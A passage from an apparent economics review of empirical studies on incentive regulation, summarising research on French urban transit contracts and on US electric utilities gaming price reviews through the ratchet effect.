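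In *Incentive Regulatory Policies*, Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002) avoid part of this difficulty by studying contracts that require no report. French cities either paid their bus and tram operators a fixed price or reimbursed the operators' costs and added a fee. The model assumes that operators with fixed prices economise fully and that those with reimbursed costs have no reason to. In the earlier example, an operator with a fixed price and a final cost of 80 would then have an innate cost of 90, the same as an operator with reimbursed costs of 90. If professional pride led the second operator's managers to save 4, that operator's innate cost would be 94, and the model would overestimate its ability.

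Gagnepain and Ivaldi used their estimates to compare the cities' contracts with the best ones available to regulators who couldn't see ability. Contracts that reimbursed costs did worse than any of these. Fixed-price contracts did better than the best contract for an uninformed regulator but worse than the ideal. Gagnepain and Ivaldi take this as a sign that cities using fixed prices knew more about their operators than the standard model assumes.

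*Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation* (Abito, 2020) studies American electric utilities, whose regulators periodically reset prices to match costs. A utility can win higher prices by wasting fuel while the regulator measures its costs, then keep the savings if it becomes more efficient afterwards. Abito used changes in fuel efficiency around these price reviews to estimate how much the regulator loses by not knowing how efficient each utility could be, and concluded that better incentive contracts would bring substantial gains.

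His evidence supports the ratchet effect without relying on a company's stated forecast. It also suggests a limit to the British comparisons of forecasts with spending. A company that holds back in this way keeps both its forecast and its spending high, so the forecast may prove accurate even though the regulator still hasn't learned how cheaply the company could do the work.
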